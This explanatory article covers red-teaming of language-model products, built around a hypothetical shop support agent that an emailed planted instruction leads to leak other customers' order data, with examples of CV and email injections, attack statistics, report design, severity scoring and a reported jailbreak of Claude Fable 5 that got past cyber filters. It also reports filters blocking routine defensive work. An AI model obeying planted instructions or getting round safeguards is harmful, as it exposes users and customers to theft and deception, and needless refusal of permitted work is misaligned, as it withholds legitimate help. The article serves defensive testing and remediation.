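# Actionable red-team findings for language models: how reports lead to fixes and to blocks at run time

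## What red teams find in language-model systems, and why it is hard to patch

A red team attacks a system with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses before someone hostile does. The practice comes from computer security, where it is usually clear whether the team has succeeded, for example in getting the administrator's password. Red teams now also attack products built on large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting systems behind chatbots and software agents that carry out tasks. In these products, they look for exploited behaviours, which are things the system does under attack that its owner does not want, such as sending data to an outsider.

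The testers study how the product works, decide who might want to attack it and why, and then try attacks, some written by hand and some generated by software. The *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, divides the work into four areas: the model, the implementation around it, the infrastructure, and behaviour at run time. At the end, the team hands over a report made up of findings. Each finding documents one way the team made the system misbehave and includes the evidence for it.

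OWASP asks red teams to provide "actionable reports with clear remediation steps" and to test again after the fixes are made. This is reasonable for a conventional flaw, since whoever finds it can often see how to fix it. With a language model, the remediation step is often unclear, and the people who receive the report may have no access to the part that failed.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

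A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. For example, a homework helper might refuse to hand out finished answers, and a pupil might jailbreak it by asking it to play a teacher who is writing the answer key.

In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in text that a model will read, and the model follows them as if its user or operator had given them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides text in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model does so. This is an indirect prompt injection because the candidate never had access to the recruiter's system.

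In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, while in an indirect injection the user is usually the victim and may notice nothing. The categories overlap. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, point out that an injection can have a jailbreak as its goal. They also count data theft and misuse of tools as prompt injection, and those become serious once a model can take actions.

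### Testing a model and testing an application

A tester who has only the model can send it text and read its replies, so the worst result is text that the model should not have written. An application adds other software around the model. Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025), in *LLM in the Middle*, list user interfaces, databases and modules that process input and output among the possible parts of an LLM system, and argue that a security assessment has to cover weaknesses in all of them.

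Some of those parts change what an attack can do. Retrieval places fetched documents in the model's input, and memory carries text over from earlier sessions, so both open more routes for hostile text. Tools are functions that the model can ask the application to run, such as a database search or an outgoing email, and they let that text have effects outside the conversation. Natanzi and Tang observe that the same string can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. Testing an agent therefore means looking for failures that have no counterpart in a single exchange with a chatbot. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* lists unauthorised tool calls, hijacked goals and lasting corruption of the agent's memory among these failures.

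A model's resistance to attack in one setting is weak evidence that it will resist attack in another. According to figures Anthropic published in February 2026 and VentureBeat reported, a prompt-injection attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the model worked through a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Added safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a similar split in OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6, with few failures when the attack came directly through the chat and more when it came through tools and external content.

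The model and the application also often have different owners. The model developer trains the model, and the deployer builds and runs a product on it.

### An invented case: the shop's support agent

A hypothetical shop runs an LLM agent on its support inbox. The agent reads customer emails and can look up orders, issue refunds and send email. The shop, as the deployer, pays a model developer for access to the model and cannot retrain it.

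A red team sends the agent an email containing a planted instruction. The agent looks up another customer's order history and sends it to an address outside the shop. The team runs the test 40 times, and the agent leaks the data in 14 of them. The attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produce the unwanted behaviour, is 35%.

David C's rule of thumb for judging the possible damage is to assume that the attacker has direct access to any tool the model can call. For the shop, that means anyone who can write to the support address has a fair chance of using its order lookup and outgoing mail. The same model can also call the refund tool. The red team has demonstrated a leak but not a fraudulent refund, though nothing in the set-up described so far rules one out.

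### The path of a request

To see where the shop could have stopped the leak, it helps to follow one email through the system.

| Step | What happens in the shop | Where a check can sit |
|---|---|---|
| User | A customer's email arrives | Before the model reads it: screen the text |
| Application | The shop's code joins its own standing instructions and the email into one prompt | While building the prompt: mark which text comes from outside |
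| Retrieved content | The code adds order records or earlier messages | On the way in: limit the sources and screen what they return |
| Model | The model writes a reply or proposes a tool call | Inside the model: only the developer's training acts here |
| Tool | The shop's code runs the lookup, the refund or the outgoing email | Before the code runs it: allow, refuse or hold the call |
| Output | A reply goes back to the customer | Before it leaves: screen the text |

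In operation, a single email can make the agent repeat the middle steps of the path several times, because the result of an order lookup goes back into the prompt. In this shop, the user's message is also the untrusted content, because anybody can send one. The leak happens at the tool step, when the agent emails a third party, regardless of what it then writes to the person who contacted support.

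To send an email, the model produces text that names a tool and fills in details such as the recipient and the message, and the application's code then carries out the request. Ordinary software can refuse the request before it is carried out. A check at that point is an action rule, while a classifier that scores the text going in or coming out is a filter. Both are forms of runtime enforcement, meaning checks outside the model that can block, alter or hold something while the system runs.

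Checking only an agent's final reply would be a poor choice, because an attack can keep its effects out of that reply. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which an attack generally had to make the agent do something harmful and keep any trace of it out of the final response. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent mail, and a spoofed marketing email gets the assistant to mark a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, which looks normal to the user. In most of the 41 scenarios, the organisers detected the harmful action by using code to match the agent's tool calls against a target pattern, and used a separate judge for the visible reply.

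### No faulty line of code

A programmer who receives an ordinary bug report looks for the line of code that causes the problem. The usual comparison is SQL injection, a nearly thirty-year-old attack on websites. Someone types a database command into a form field, and the site passes it to the database, which runs it. To close the hole, the programmer finds the code that combines the site's own command with the user's input and replaces it with a parameterised query, which keeps the two separate so that the database can never interpret the input as an instruction.

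The shop's engineers have no equivalent place to look, because their instructions and the customer's email reach the model as one run of text, and the model predicts what comes next from all of it. David C argues that prompt injection may therefore never have a complete fix, as SQL injection does. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that an outsider can manipulate into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. Developers can train a model to prioritize its operator's instructions, or mark the outside text as data. These methods can make an attack less likely to work, but in his view they add a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology does not have.

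How low the odds of a successful attack can go is less settled than that argument may suggest. Anthropic reports that in its own tests of its own software, attacks on browser agents running Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 scenarios. This result prompted the headline of The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, in which attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The same post holds that prevention is impossible in the general case, but that blocking specific cases is getting much better.

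A tenfold difference between models is worth having, but a more robust model only makes the flaw trigger less often. It doesn't remove the flaw, as a bug fix like the parameterised query would. Anyone can write to a support inbox at any time, so even a more robust model has to withstand many attempts.

### Outputs that vary between runs

The shop's agent leaked in 14 of 40 runs on the same email. Some of this variation is deliberate. At each step, a model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), and the software picks one partly at random. Engineers can remove this randomness by setting a parameter called the temperature to zero, which makes the software always pick the most likely token. Hosted models still vary at this setting. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the remaining variation to server load. A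 server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which affects how the results are rounded. The shop can't control how many other requests the server is handling.

This breaks the usual routine for handling a bug, in which an engineer reproduces the problem, changes something and sees it disappear. If each run leaks with probability 0.35, independently of the others, an engineer who tries the attack three times will see no leak with probability 0.65³, or about 27%. Even a careful engineer could then close the report as impossible to reproduce. Repeated attempts help the attacker, whose chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, or 88% for five emails at *p* = 0.35.

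Real attempts do not follow that formula exactly. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, describes tests of a late-2024 model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on five tasks that an injected instruction might set an agent. The attacks' average success rate was 57% after one attempt and 80% after 25. If every task had a 57% chance of success on every try, the average after 25 tries would have been almost 100%. It was lower presumably because some tasks rarely worked however often the testers repeated them. An average can combine one behaviour that almost always succeeds with another that almost never does, so the shop needs the rate for its own leak.

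OWASP concludes that testing has to move from pass-or-fail results towards statistical thresholds and continued monitoring. For the shop, one clean rerun after a change proves very little.

### Many wordings of one attack

Blocking the exact email the red team sent would be easy but nearly useless. David C warns against lists of forbidden phrases because there are endless ways to say the same thing to a language model, and an attacker needs only one that is not on the list.

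Dziemian and colleagues ran a competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The participants produced 8,648 successful attacks, after the organisers removed exact duplicates for each combination of model and target behaviour. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes accumulated at a roughly constant rate, so the participants were not running out of attacks that worked. Some strategies worked across 21 of the 41 target behaviours and across several model families.

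These rates don't predict how often attacks on the shop would succeed. Participants could see the conversation before writing their injection and knew which action they had to trigger, while a stranger emailing the support address would have neither advantage. The organisers treat the results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks. The variety of attacks is still relevant to the shop, because a finding that records one email is only one example of the many related attacks the shop has to deal with.

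Resistance to known attacks can also make a model look more secure than it is. NIST staff and red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks specifically for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On tasks they had held back for testing, the new attacks succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack. The new attacks also worked in three simulated settings they weren't designed for.

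### A deployer who cannot change the model

The shop can't assign its own staff to fix the model that followed the planted instruction, as it could with a bug in its own code, because the model belongs to another company. It can report the behaviour and hope that a later version resists such instructions, but it controls neither the training nor the timetable. The organisers of the competition also had to leave fixes to the models' developers, and Dziemian and colleagues sent each developer the attack data for its own models.

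Deployers cannot rely on a model upgrade to make their systems safer. According to figures in Schneier on Security, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time, barely less than the 20.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. The rates for two other GPT-5.6 variants, Terra and Luna, were 30.4% and 43.9%. A deployer that switches between variants for reasons unrelated to security could more than double its exposure without changing its own code.

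The shop still chooses the model and controls most of the system around it, including which records the agent can look up, which tools it has, where its emails may go and what happens before a proposed action runs. A report that reads only "the model is vulnerable to prompt injection" gives the shop's engineers no way to tell which of these to change.

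## What a finding must contain before anyone can act on it

When the report on the support agent arrives, the shop's engineers have to reproduce the leak, and someone has to decide how urgent it is. Then a team has to make a change and show that it worked. Each of these jobs needs different information, so a usable finding may need a page or two even when a single email caused the leak.

### Recreating the attack

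The engineers first need to know which system the red team attacked. The finding should give the release of the shop's own application and the exact version of the model, because a developer may update the model behind a product name. It should also include the system prompt, which is the shop's standing instructions to the model, and a list of the agent's tools with the permissions of each. OWASP AI Exchange tells testers to use the same versions, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as the live product, and to send attacks through the product's own interface so that they go through the same filters as real traffic. If the test copy's email tool could reach any address and the live tool can't, the shop may have no leak to fix.

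A finding also needs the full transcript and the tool log. The transcript holds everything the model read and wrote. The tool log holds each call the agent made, with its details and what came back. The log is more useful for this leak. Suppose that in 9 of the 26 runs without a leak, the agent looked up the other customer's orders but sent nothing. Someone who read only the outgoing mail would count those runs as harmless. The log would show unauthorised lookups in 23 of the 40 runs, which makes the order lookup an obvious place to look for a fix.

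The red team also has to say how it decided that a run succeeded. OWASP AI Exchange recommends pairing each attack with an automated check, and notes that when an attack triggers actions, checking their effects usually works better than scanning the model's text. The shop's testers could create a fictitious customer, put a unique string in that customer's order, and search the outgoing mail for it. Using a fictitious customer also keeps real customers' data out of the test.

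### Who could attack, and what the shop would lose

The attacker's starting position is what someone needs before the attack can begin, such as an account, a password or inside knowledge. It determines how many people could try the attack. In the shop's case, the planted instruction names the victim by email address, so the attacker needs only that address. OWASP AI Exchange says the likelihood of an indirect injection depends on whether an attacker can get the hostile text into the data unnoticed. A support inbox accepts mail from anyone, so almost nothing prevents this.

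A finding should also name the policy that the behaviour violates, because the policy determines whether the behaviour is a defect. For example, the shop might have a rule that the agent discloses order data only to the customer who placed the order. If it has no such rule, an engineer can reasonably reply that the agent did what its permissions allowed, and whoever owns the product first needs to write one.

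A finding must include the business consequence so that managers know what they would be accepting if they left the flaw in place. "Data leak" is too vague. A manager who knows that an outsider can obtain one customer's name, address and purchases with each email can weigh that against the cost of switching the agent off for a week. Severity scores are based on the same information, but a manager can't check a score if the report leaves that information out.

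### The attack success rate and its uncertainty

An attack success rate means little unless the report defines an attempt and a success. For the shop, an attempt is one delivery of the email to a fresh session of the agent. A success is an outgoing email that carries another customer's order data to an outside address. The rate is then 14 of 40, or 35%. If the team counted unauthorised lookups instead, the rate for the same runs would be 23 of 40, or about 58%.

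The finding should give the counts as well as the percentage, because 40 runs only estimate the underlying rate. A confidence interval shows how rough the estimate is. One suitable choice is the Wilson interval, which for an observed rate *p̂* in *n* runs is

(*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence. Putting in 0.35 and 40 gives a range of about 22% to 50%. If many teams repeated the whole experiment and each calculated its own interval, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate. A simpler textbook formula gives nearly the same answer here, but it breaks down at the extremes. After 40 runs with no leak it would put the rate at exactly zero with no uncertainty, which matters when someone retests a fix.

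With 7 leaks in 20 runs, the rate would still be 35%, but the interval would widen to 18% to 57%. With 140 in 400, it would narrow to roughly 30% to 40%. Whether the extra runs are worthwhile depends on the decision. The shop would want to stop this leak whether the rate was 22% or 50%, so 40 runs are enough to start work. It would need many more to show that a change had cut the rate from 35% to 25%.

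The interval applies only to this email tested against this configuration. With different wording, another model version or a longer conversation, the rate could be far outside it.

Putting the two ends of the interval into the formula turns the 88% chance of at least one leak in five emails into a range of 71% to 97%. These figures assume that attempts are independent, meaning that knowing the result of one doesn't help predict the next, and the shop can't be sure of that. Suppose the attack works 70% of the time on customers with recent orders, who make up half the customer base, and never on anyone else. The average is still 35%, but an attacker who picks one customer at random and sends five emails about that person succeeds only about 50% of the time, because no number of attempts will work on the other half. The chance could also be higher than the formula predicts if the attacker rewrites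 the email after each failure, or lower if the shop notices the first attempt and blocks the sender. A finding should therefore report repeated attempts that the team actually made, and label any figure from the formula as a calculation.

Low success rates still matter when attackers can retry for free. If an emailed attack causes a leak 1% of the time, 100 independent emails have about a 63% chance of causing at least one leak. OWASP AI Exchange warns against dismissing a rare, high-impact outcome just because testers seldom saw it.

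The finding also needs a baseline to compare the rate with. OWASP's 2025 guide raises the problem of separating an attacker's effect from a model's ordinary mistakes, since a model may be right only 90-odd percent of the time. In the shop's case, the tester can separate them by running the same email 40 times with the planted instruction removed. If the agent never misdirects an order history in those runs, the instruction very probably caused the leaks. If it does so four times, the shop also has a problem that occurs without an attacker.

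### From the evidence to a repair

The variants that the team tried show how broad a repair has to be. OWASP AI Exchange suggests swapping in synonyms, encoding the text or changing its format, and testing single messages separately from longer exchanges, because resistance to one message doesn't predict resistance over a session. It gives little weight to the fact that an attack fails when its wording changes slightly, since attackers have tools that generate such changes. So if only two of six rewordings had worked against the shop, that would be a weak reason to lower the finding's priority. If five of six had worked, the repair would have to cover much more than the original email.

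A good finding also lists what the team did not try. OWASP AI Exchange treats gaps in coverage as findings. If the report omits that the shop's red team never tested the refund tool, a reader may well assume the tool is safe.

The shop can use the suspected cause to decide where to make the change. The red team should separate what it saw from what it infers, because a transcript doesn't show why a model followed an instruction. Some causes outside the model can be tested directly, though. OWASP AI Exchange recommends testing the checks on tool calls without the model, by sending hand-made calls directly to the part of the system that controls access. At the shop, an engineer would call the order lookup with the agent's credentials while handling one customer's ticket, and ask for another customer's orders. If the records come back, the lookup doesn't check whose orders it returns.

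This test helps the people doing the repair a good deal, because the missing check in the lookup should show up every time, while the leak happens in about a third of runs. An engineer can reproduce the problem in a minute, fix it in ordinary code and confirm the fix with the same call. The model will still follow planted instructions afterwards, and the email tool will still send mail anywhere, so the shop can't close the whole finding.

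The last part of the finding is the remediation path, which names a change that would stop or limit the behaviour, an owner, an interim protection and a test that shows the change worked. The owner should be a team that can make the change. "Improve the model's resistance to injection" may be good advice, but nobody at the shop can carry it out. Some testing tools now produce recommendations automatically. Palo Alto Networks' *Remediation Recommendations for AI Red Teaming Risk Assessment* describes scan reports that rank possible measures by effectiveness and feasibility. This is a vendor's account of its own product, and someone at the shop must still match each measure to a team.

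An interim block protects customers while the owner works on the repair, and helps determine whether the agent can stay online. The finding can be closed once the repair passes the closing test. The red team and the owner should agree on that test before the repair begins, because later they may be tempted to accept the first clean rerun as sufficient.

### Two write-ups of the same leak

The table compares a weak report of the shop's leak with a strong one. The shop and the details in the strong report are hypothetical.

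| Field | Weak write-up | Strong write-up |
|---|---|---|
| Model and application version | "The AI support agent" | The developer's dated model version; shop application release 4.2 |
| System prompt | Missing | Full text attached |
| Tool permissions | Missing | Order lookup: any customer. Email: any address. Refunds: enabled, not tested |
| Transcript and tool log | One screenshot | All 40 runs, with every tool call and its result |
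| Attacker's starting position | "An attacker" | Anyone who can email support and knows a customer's email address |
| Policy violated | "Data security" | The agent discloses order data only to the customer who placed the order |
| Business consequence | "Critical" | An outsider gets one customer's name, address and purchases per successful email |
| Success rate | "We were able to extract data" | 14 of 40 runs (35%, interval 22% to 50%); 0 of 40 without the planted instruction |
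| Variants tried | Missing | Six rewordings, ten runs each; five of the six leaked at least once |
| Suspected cause | "Prompt injection" | The model follows instructions in emails; the lookup returns any customer's orders, as a direct call confirmed; the email tool accepts any recipient |
| Proposed fix and owner | "Strengthen the guardrails" | Orders team: return only the verified customer's orders. Support-software team: send only to that customer |
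| Interim block | Missing | Hold the agent's emails to any other address until a member of staff approves them |
| Closing test | "Retest after fixing" | Repeat the direct call, which must fail; rerun the original email, the six rewordings and some new ones; check that ordinary tickets still get answers |

Everything in the weak version is true, but an engineer who received it would still have to ask the red team for most of the right-hand column or work it out again. The strong version takes more work to produce, including from the shop, which has to give the testers its system prompt and access to its logs.

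### What OWASP asks of red teams

OWASP's 2025 guide recommends that teams record every vulnerability and exploit scenario, assess the consequences of exploitation, and hold a debriefing on their methods. OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0*, from February 2026, helps buyers tell a serious test from one that only runs a stock set of jailbreak prompts.

Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* describes criteria for choosing a vendor. They favour providers whose multi-turn attacks buyers can reproduce and whose reports connect technical failures to business impact. The criteria also include human verification of any high-severity finding and metrics with a clear meaning, such as the rate of unsafe tool calls. They come with a warning about scores whose calculation the provider won't explain.

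The criteria also include logs detailed enough to replay a multi-step attack deterministically. Although a model's outputs vary, an engineer can do this by feeding the recorded tool calls back into the application without running the model. For the shop, such a replay would show whether the new code refuses the 14 emails that leaked data. The shop would need fresh runs of the model to measure how often it proposes those emails again.

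A complete finding is sensitive because it contains a working attack and possibly customer data. Help Net Security reports that buyers should get specific answers about how long the provider keeps prompts and outputs, who can see them, and whether any data goes to outside model companies.

The German security firm usd, which sells tests of this kind, reviewed the criteria soon after they appeared. In *OWASP “Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0”* (2026), usd calls them solid guidance but objects to dividing systems into simple and advanced. A chatbot that looks simple may handle sensitive data or trigger actions, so the shop's agent would be easy to misclassify. usd also finds that the guide emphasizes automated tools too much and looks at the AI component too much in isolation from the web pages, interfaces and permissions around it.

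The firm that complains about automation has a commercial interest in doing so, since it sells the work of human experts, and the criteria do require human verification where the stakes are high. The point about isolation is stronger, because the missing check in the shop's order lookup is a conventional access-control flaw. A team that only wrote prompts could record the leak 14 times without finding that flaw. OWASP AI Exchange also recommends combining AI red teaming with conventional security testing.

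### Whether fuller reports lead to more repairs

The best evidence on what a report should contain comes from ordinary software. In *What Makes a Good Bug Report?*, Zimmermann, Premraj and colleagues (2010) surveyed experienced developers and bug reporters on the open-source projects Apache, Eclipse and Mozilla. They received 466 responses and kept 345 after a consistency check. Developers most valued steps to reproduce the bug, followed by stack traces (records of what the program was executing when it failed) and test cases. Errors in those steps and incomplete information delayed them most. One developer named absent information, rather than wrong information, as the biggest cause of delay.

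Reporters mostly knew what developers would find useful. Their ranking had a correlation of 0.839 with the developers' own, where 1 means identical rankings. But what they supplied had almost no correlation with what developers considered important. The main reason seems to be that the most useful items were also the hardest to get. Red teams face a similar obstacle because the tool log, which serves much the same purpose as a stack trace, is on the deployer's servers. The shop should arrange access before the test starts, because testers who can't get the log can't include it, even if they are reminded to write fuller reports.

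The survey also suggests that duplicate reports can add useful information, although they are usually seen as clutter. When the researchers merged duplicates on Eclipse into the original report, the number of stack traces per report rose by about 180%. By analogy, the shop's red team should file its six rewordings as evidence for one finding, which keeps the extra information without creating six tickets.

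Zimmermann and colleagues then looked at 150,000 reports from the same projects. Developers fixed bugs sooner when the reports included stack traces or were easy to read. This is a correlation, and a crash that leaves a stack trace may be easier to fix regardless of the report. In a smaller sample of reports that developers had rated for quality, the ratings had almost no relation to how long the fix took. Fix time may also depend on how urgent the bug is and how hard it is to repair.

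The evidence for including a proposed fix is more encouraging. Zimmermann and colleagues cite work by Weimer on a tool that writes bug reports automatically. In that work, reports with a patch were three times as likely to get attention as standard ones. However, a patch is a finished code change. The shop's red team could perhaps supply one for the order lookup, but not for the model's tendency to follow planted instructions.

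Experiments on security notices come closer to measuring whether a report causes a repair. For *You've Got Vulnerability* (2016), Li, Durumeric and colleagues notified thousands of network operators about exposed industrial control systems, misconfigured firewalls, and servers that attackers could use to flood other sites with traffic. They randomly varied who received the message and how much it contained. The longest version explained how they had found the problem and how to fix it. Two weeks after they sent this version directly to operators, the share who had fixed at least one machine was 2.4 times the comparison group's share for firewalls and three times for control systems. Notices about the servers that could flood other sites had no significant effect. Even the best version led at most 18% of recipients to act, and repeat messages didn't help.

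Detail alone had a limited effect. After two days, the long messages had done about 56% better than the short ones, but the gap then narrowed and was not statistically significant. The choice of recipient had a clearer effect. Two days after the firewall notices went out, 9.8% of the operators who got the long message directly had acted, compared with 3.1% when the notice went through a national computer emergency response team.

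Other experiments found that detail helps. Vasek and Moore, in *Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?*, used reports of infected websites from autumn 2011 and found that detailed notices had an immediate effect. In *Understanding the role of sender reputation in abuse reporting and cleanup*, a randomised trial, detailed reports raised cleanup rates whether they came from an individual, a university or an established anti-malware organisation. The trial found no sign that reputation made a difference, although some developers in the bug-report survey had said that well-known reporters get more attention. Demonstrating the flaw may add little, however. *Make notifications great again* reports that a demonstration led to no more repairs than a plain message.

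Many notices also fail because nobody reads them. *Hey, You Have a Problem* (Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues, 2016) found that owners who read a report fixed the problem about 40% of the time, but only 5.8% of reports reached anyone.

Unlike most of these recipients, the shop commissioned the test and expects the report, so the low overall repair rates are probably a poor guide to how it will respond. The bug-report results may not fully apply either, since Zimmermann and colleagues don't claim that they hold for closed-source software, and all of these studies deal with conventional flaws that have a known kind of repair. The value of working reproduction steps and of reaching the right person seems most likely to carry over. For the shop, that would mean sending the lookup flaw straight to the team that runs the order system, with the one call that reproduces it.

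## How severity is scored, and what the Fable 5 dispute showed

The team that runs the order system has other work besides the lookup flaw, and a severity score helps it decide what to do first. In many organisations, the score also determines how quickly someone must respond and who else has to know. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic commits to start deploying preliminary protections against the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, as soon as it has confirmed their severity. The company will also notify the US government about significant jailbreaks.

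Anthropic made these commitments after a dispute over how serious one jailbreak was. The company and the government had no agreed severity scale, and one of the most capable models on the market was unavailable worldwide for 19 days.

### The standard score for software flaws

Security teams usually rate software flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained by FIRST, an association of incident-response teams. For the base score, a rater answers fixed questions about how hard the flaw is to exploit and how much confidentiality, integrity or availability the affected system loses. Each answer has a number, and a formula combines the numbers.

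The shop's leak shows where this becomes difficult. The figures here come from version 3.1 of CVSS, which many teams still use although FIRST released version 4.0 in 2023. An attacker can reach the support agent over the internet and needs no account, and nobody at the shop has to click on anything. Suppose the rater also decides that the attack complexity is low and the loss of confidentiality is high. The part of the score for exploitability is then

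8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.9

and the part for impact is 6.42 × 0.56 ≈ 3.6. CVSS rounds the total up to 7.5, which counts as high.

Another rater could reasonably disagree about the complexity. Under CVSS, complexity is low when an attacker can expect repeatable success, and high when success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control. The planted email works 35% of the time. Someone who sends five will probably get the data, which suggests low complexity. But any single email is more likely to fail than to succeed, and the sender can't influence which ones work, which suggests high. Rating the complexity high lowers the score to 5.9, or medium. If the rater also decides that the loss of confidentiality is low, because each email exposes only one customer, the same 14 leaks in 40 runs that the first rater scored as high severity get a 3.7, or low.

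CVSS also works best when the flaw is in one component. A rater who scores only the order lookup gets 6.5, because an attacker needs the agent's credentials to call it. The email tool works as designed, so it has no flaw to score. But the leak depends on both tools and on a model that follows instructions in emails.

Jailbreaks fit CVSS even less well, because the harm comes later, on somebody else's system. When a jailbroken model writes attack code for someone, the developer's servers keep running and lose no data. With no loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, the base score is zero, however dangerous the code is.

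Security teams often supplement CVSS, because a severe flaw may never attract an attacker. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System, for example, estimates the chance that someone will exploit a published vulnerability within 30 days. It covers only vulnerabilities listed in the public catalogue, so it has no estimate for a leak in one shop's support agent.

### Amazon's report and the export controls

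Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive security work, through its Project Glasswing programme. Fable 5 was available to everyone, with filters meant to stop it from helping with cyberattacks.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past those safeguards. The model identified software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of Amazon's report and imposed export controls on both models on 12 June, three days after their release. CyberScoop attributes the decision to alarm within the Trump administration over the report. According to Tom's Hardware, the order barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those on Anthropic's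 staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new filter, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, had tested it. Bove (2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

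Anthropic says the finding was minor. Its staff gave the tasks from Amazon's report to less capable models and found that many of them, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model they tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. The company concluded that the technique exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart. Its filters deliberately block some probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and it says Amazon's technique bypassed only that margin.

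The government's public statements were more about the process than the finding. Paubox, an email-security company, quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as writing that his department and Anthropic had worked together to "analyze and approve Fable 5". That wording implies that the release depended on the department's approval. It doesn't cover how severe the department thought the jailbreak was, or whether the department accepted the comparison with weaker models.

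### The replacement filter

According to Anthropic, the new filter blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. In a very small fraction of cases, the model may still provide some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The 99% figure does not measure how often the filter would stop other techniques aimed at the same behaviour, and attackers have good reason to look for them.

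The filter also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic acknowledges this but gives no rate, so outsiders can't judge whether the filter's benefits outweigh this drawback. Fable 5's safety margin was already much larger than earlier models'. Paubox reports that some security professionals had complained the existing safeguards blocked routine defensive work.

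When the filter blocks a request, it notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration in Anthropic's tests. Opus 4.8 may refuse some of these requests, but if Anthropic's comparison is right, the new filter mostly moves this work to another model and adds little security. The filter matters more if the comparison is wrong, but then the original jailbreak was also worse than Anthropic says. The government had good reason to want to know whether the comparison was right before it decided what to require.

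### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity draft

In July 2026, shortly after Fable 5's return, Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. Anthropic is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, so the company that reported the jailbreak is helping to write the rules for rating such reports. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes the proposal as explicitly modelled on CVSS. The main difference is that raters score what the attacker gains instead of what the affected system loses.

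Raters begin with capability gain, which is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools such as vulnerability scanners, public collections of exploits and other AI models. The highest score, 4, is for output that matches a human expert's work or makes experts much faster, and that would have severe consequences if misused. Unreliable output lowers the score. If a jailbroken model lists fifty supposed vulnerabilities and only three are real, the attacker still needs an expert to pick out the three.

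If the capability gain is zero, the rater stops there and gives the finding the lowest level, CJS-0 or "informational", even if the jailbreak is public and works every time.

Otherwise the rater then scores breadth, which is how many different targets, tasks or kinds of attack the technique works for. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0. Breadth counts because a real attack usually takes several steps, and a broad jailbreak is more likely to help with all of them.

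Ease of weaponization is how little effort someone who already knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack. It concerns skill at prompting language models, whereas capability gain concerns skill at hacking. A jailbreak that takes days of delicate prompting but then produces expert exploits would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

The last axis is discoverability, or how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A technique that is already public gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets 0. A researcher who publishes a jailbreak therefore raises its severity score. The higher score is accurate because more people can then use the jailbreak, but it also gives a developer an argument against researchers who want to publish.

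The rater adds the four scores and converts the total into a level from CJS-0 to CJS-4. Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. Raters can raise the calculated level if they think it understates the risk, but they can't lower it.

The draft gives three examples of reasons to raise a severity level. A single output may be bad enough to need a response, such as a new critical vulnerability in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. The jailbreak may combine with other open findings into something significantly worse. Or it may have no near-term mitigation because it exploits a basic ability of the model that will take a long time to patch.

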